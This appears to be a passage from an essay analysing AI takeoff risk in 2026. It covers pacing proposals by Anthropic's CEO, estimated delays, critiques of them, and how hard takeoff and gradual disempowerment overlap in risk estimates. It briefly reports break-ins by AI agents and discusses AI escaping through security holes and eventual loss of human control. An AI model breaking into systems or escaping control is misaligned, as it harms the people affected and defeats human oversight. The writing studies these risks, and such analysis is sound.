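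Companies did respond. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX publicly supported him, and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

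No binding halt followed. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* said Amodei's proposal was an attempt to hold back China's AI development. This criticism had some basis, because Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. A country is unlikely to accept a slowdown that its rival designed to preserve a lead.

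On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the abilities of later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommended for everyone. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much such measures would help:

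| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days after every improvement | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to training | 2–3 days for dangerous abilities generally | not estimated separately |

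These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. They do show a gap in Smith's argument, because a slowdown can continue after an explosion has started and so lengthen it as well as delay it. Under the 60–90 day rule, the period between AI that can do all AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would grow by very roughly one and a half to three months, which is far too little to turn a hard takeoff into a soft one.

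Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day waiting period. He compares it to a driver in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Even if models were six generations away from a dangerous level of ability, the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total.

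In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The training delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the overall risk very small. Fixing security problems makes it harder for an AI system to escape, but doesn't show what the system would do if it were clever enough to find another security hole.

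Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough either. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants binding rules, like those in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the standards could endanger everyone. He describes Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The warnings of 2026 were good enough for companies to notice problems, admit them and change some of their practices. But about four and a half months passed between the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's waiting period. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, that delay allowed about nine months of progress at the old pace. In a hard takeoff lasting a year, the same delay would take up more than a third of the year.

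This record doesn't make it certain that governments would fail to act in a slower takeoff. The incidents did little damage and killed nobody, and governments often act only after serious harm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, so a government that wanted to act would have some expert support. But break-ins by AI agents are unusually easy to recognise as a problem. If people slowly lost influence because employers and governments no longer needed them, there might never be an incident to investigate.

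### Can one catastrophe belong to both routes?

In the example with 9 points and 7 points, the two routes are mutually exclusive, but a real catastrophe could involve both. Suppose governments spend ten years handing over their power grids, police and armies to AI, and a hard takeoff then produces a system with the wrong goals. That system wouldn't need to overcome those institutions, because AI would already be running them.

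If a hard takeoff were 30% likely and this dependence raised its danger from 30% to 40%, the takeoff would contribute 12 percentage points of risk instead of 9. Preventing the takeoff would remove all 12, if the slower development that replaced it were safe. Preventing the dependence would remove 3 of the same 12. Adding the two reductions together would count those 3 points twice, and a pie chart of AI risk with one slice for each route couldn't show the overlap.

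In 18 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers described automated AI research as something that would make other AI risks worse. One participant said that "it just speeds up other threat models". In 17, they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Someone who doesn't expect an AI takeover but fears engineered pandemics could therefore name automated research as the most urgent risk, because it would bring dangerous biological abilities sooner.

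Similar confusion affects forecasts of when people will lose control. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to 12 months. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who complains that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean something closer to gradual disempowerment.

thezvi separates the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover, in which AI systems are clearly in charge. He expects people to lose the ability to change course gradually, even if AI progress is very fast. There could be a period in which ministers still gave orders and companies still held board meetings, but nothing they decided could alter what happened in the end. A historian might call this a hard takeoff because of how quickly AI improved, or gradual disempowerment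 because of how people lost power.

Another problem with the one-year limit is that an 18-month takeoff from human level to far beyond it would count as slower development, although it would be much more like a one-year takeoff than a twenty-year one. The next table divides an illustrative total risk of 15 points among three speeds.

| Time from human level to far beyond it | Likelihood | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
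|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 20% | 30% | 6 points |
| 1 to 5 years | 30% | 20% | 6 points |
| More than 5 years | 50% | 6% | 3 points |

With a limit of one year, hard takeoffs account for 40% of the risk in this example. Extending the limit to five years would raise their share to 80% without changing the forecast. Smith's dates and Amodei's extra year or two both concern AI that becomes superhuman within a few years, so their disagreement is largely about the middle row.
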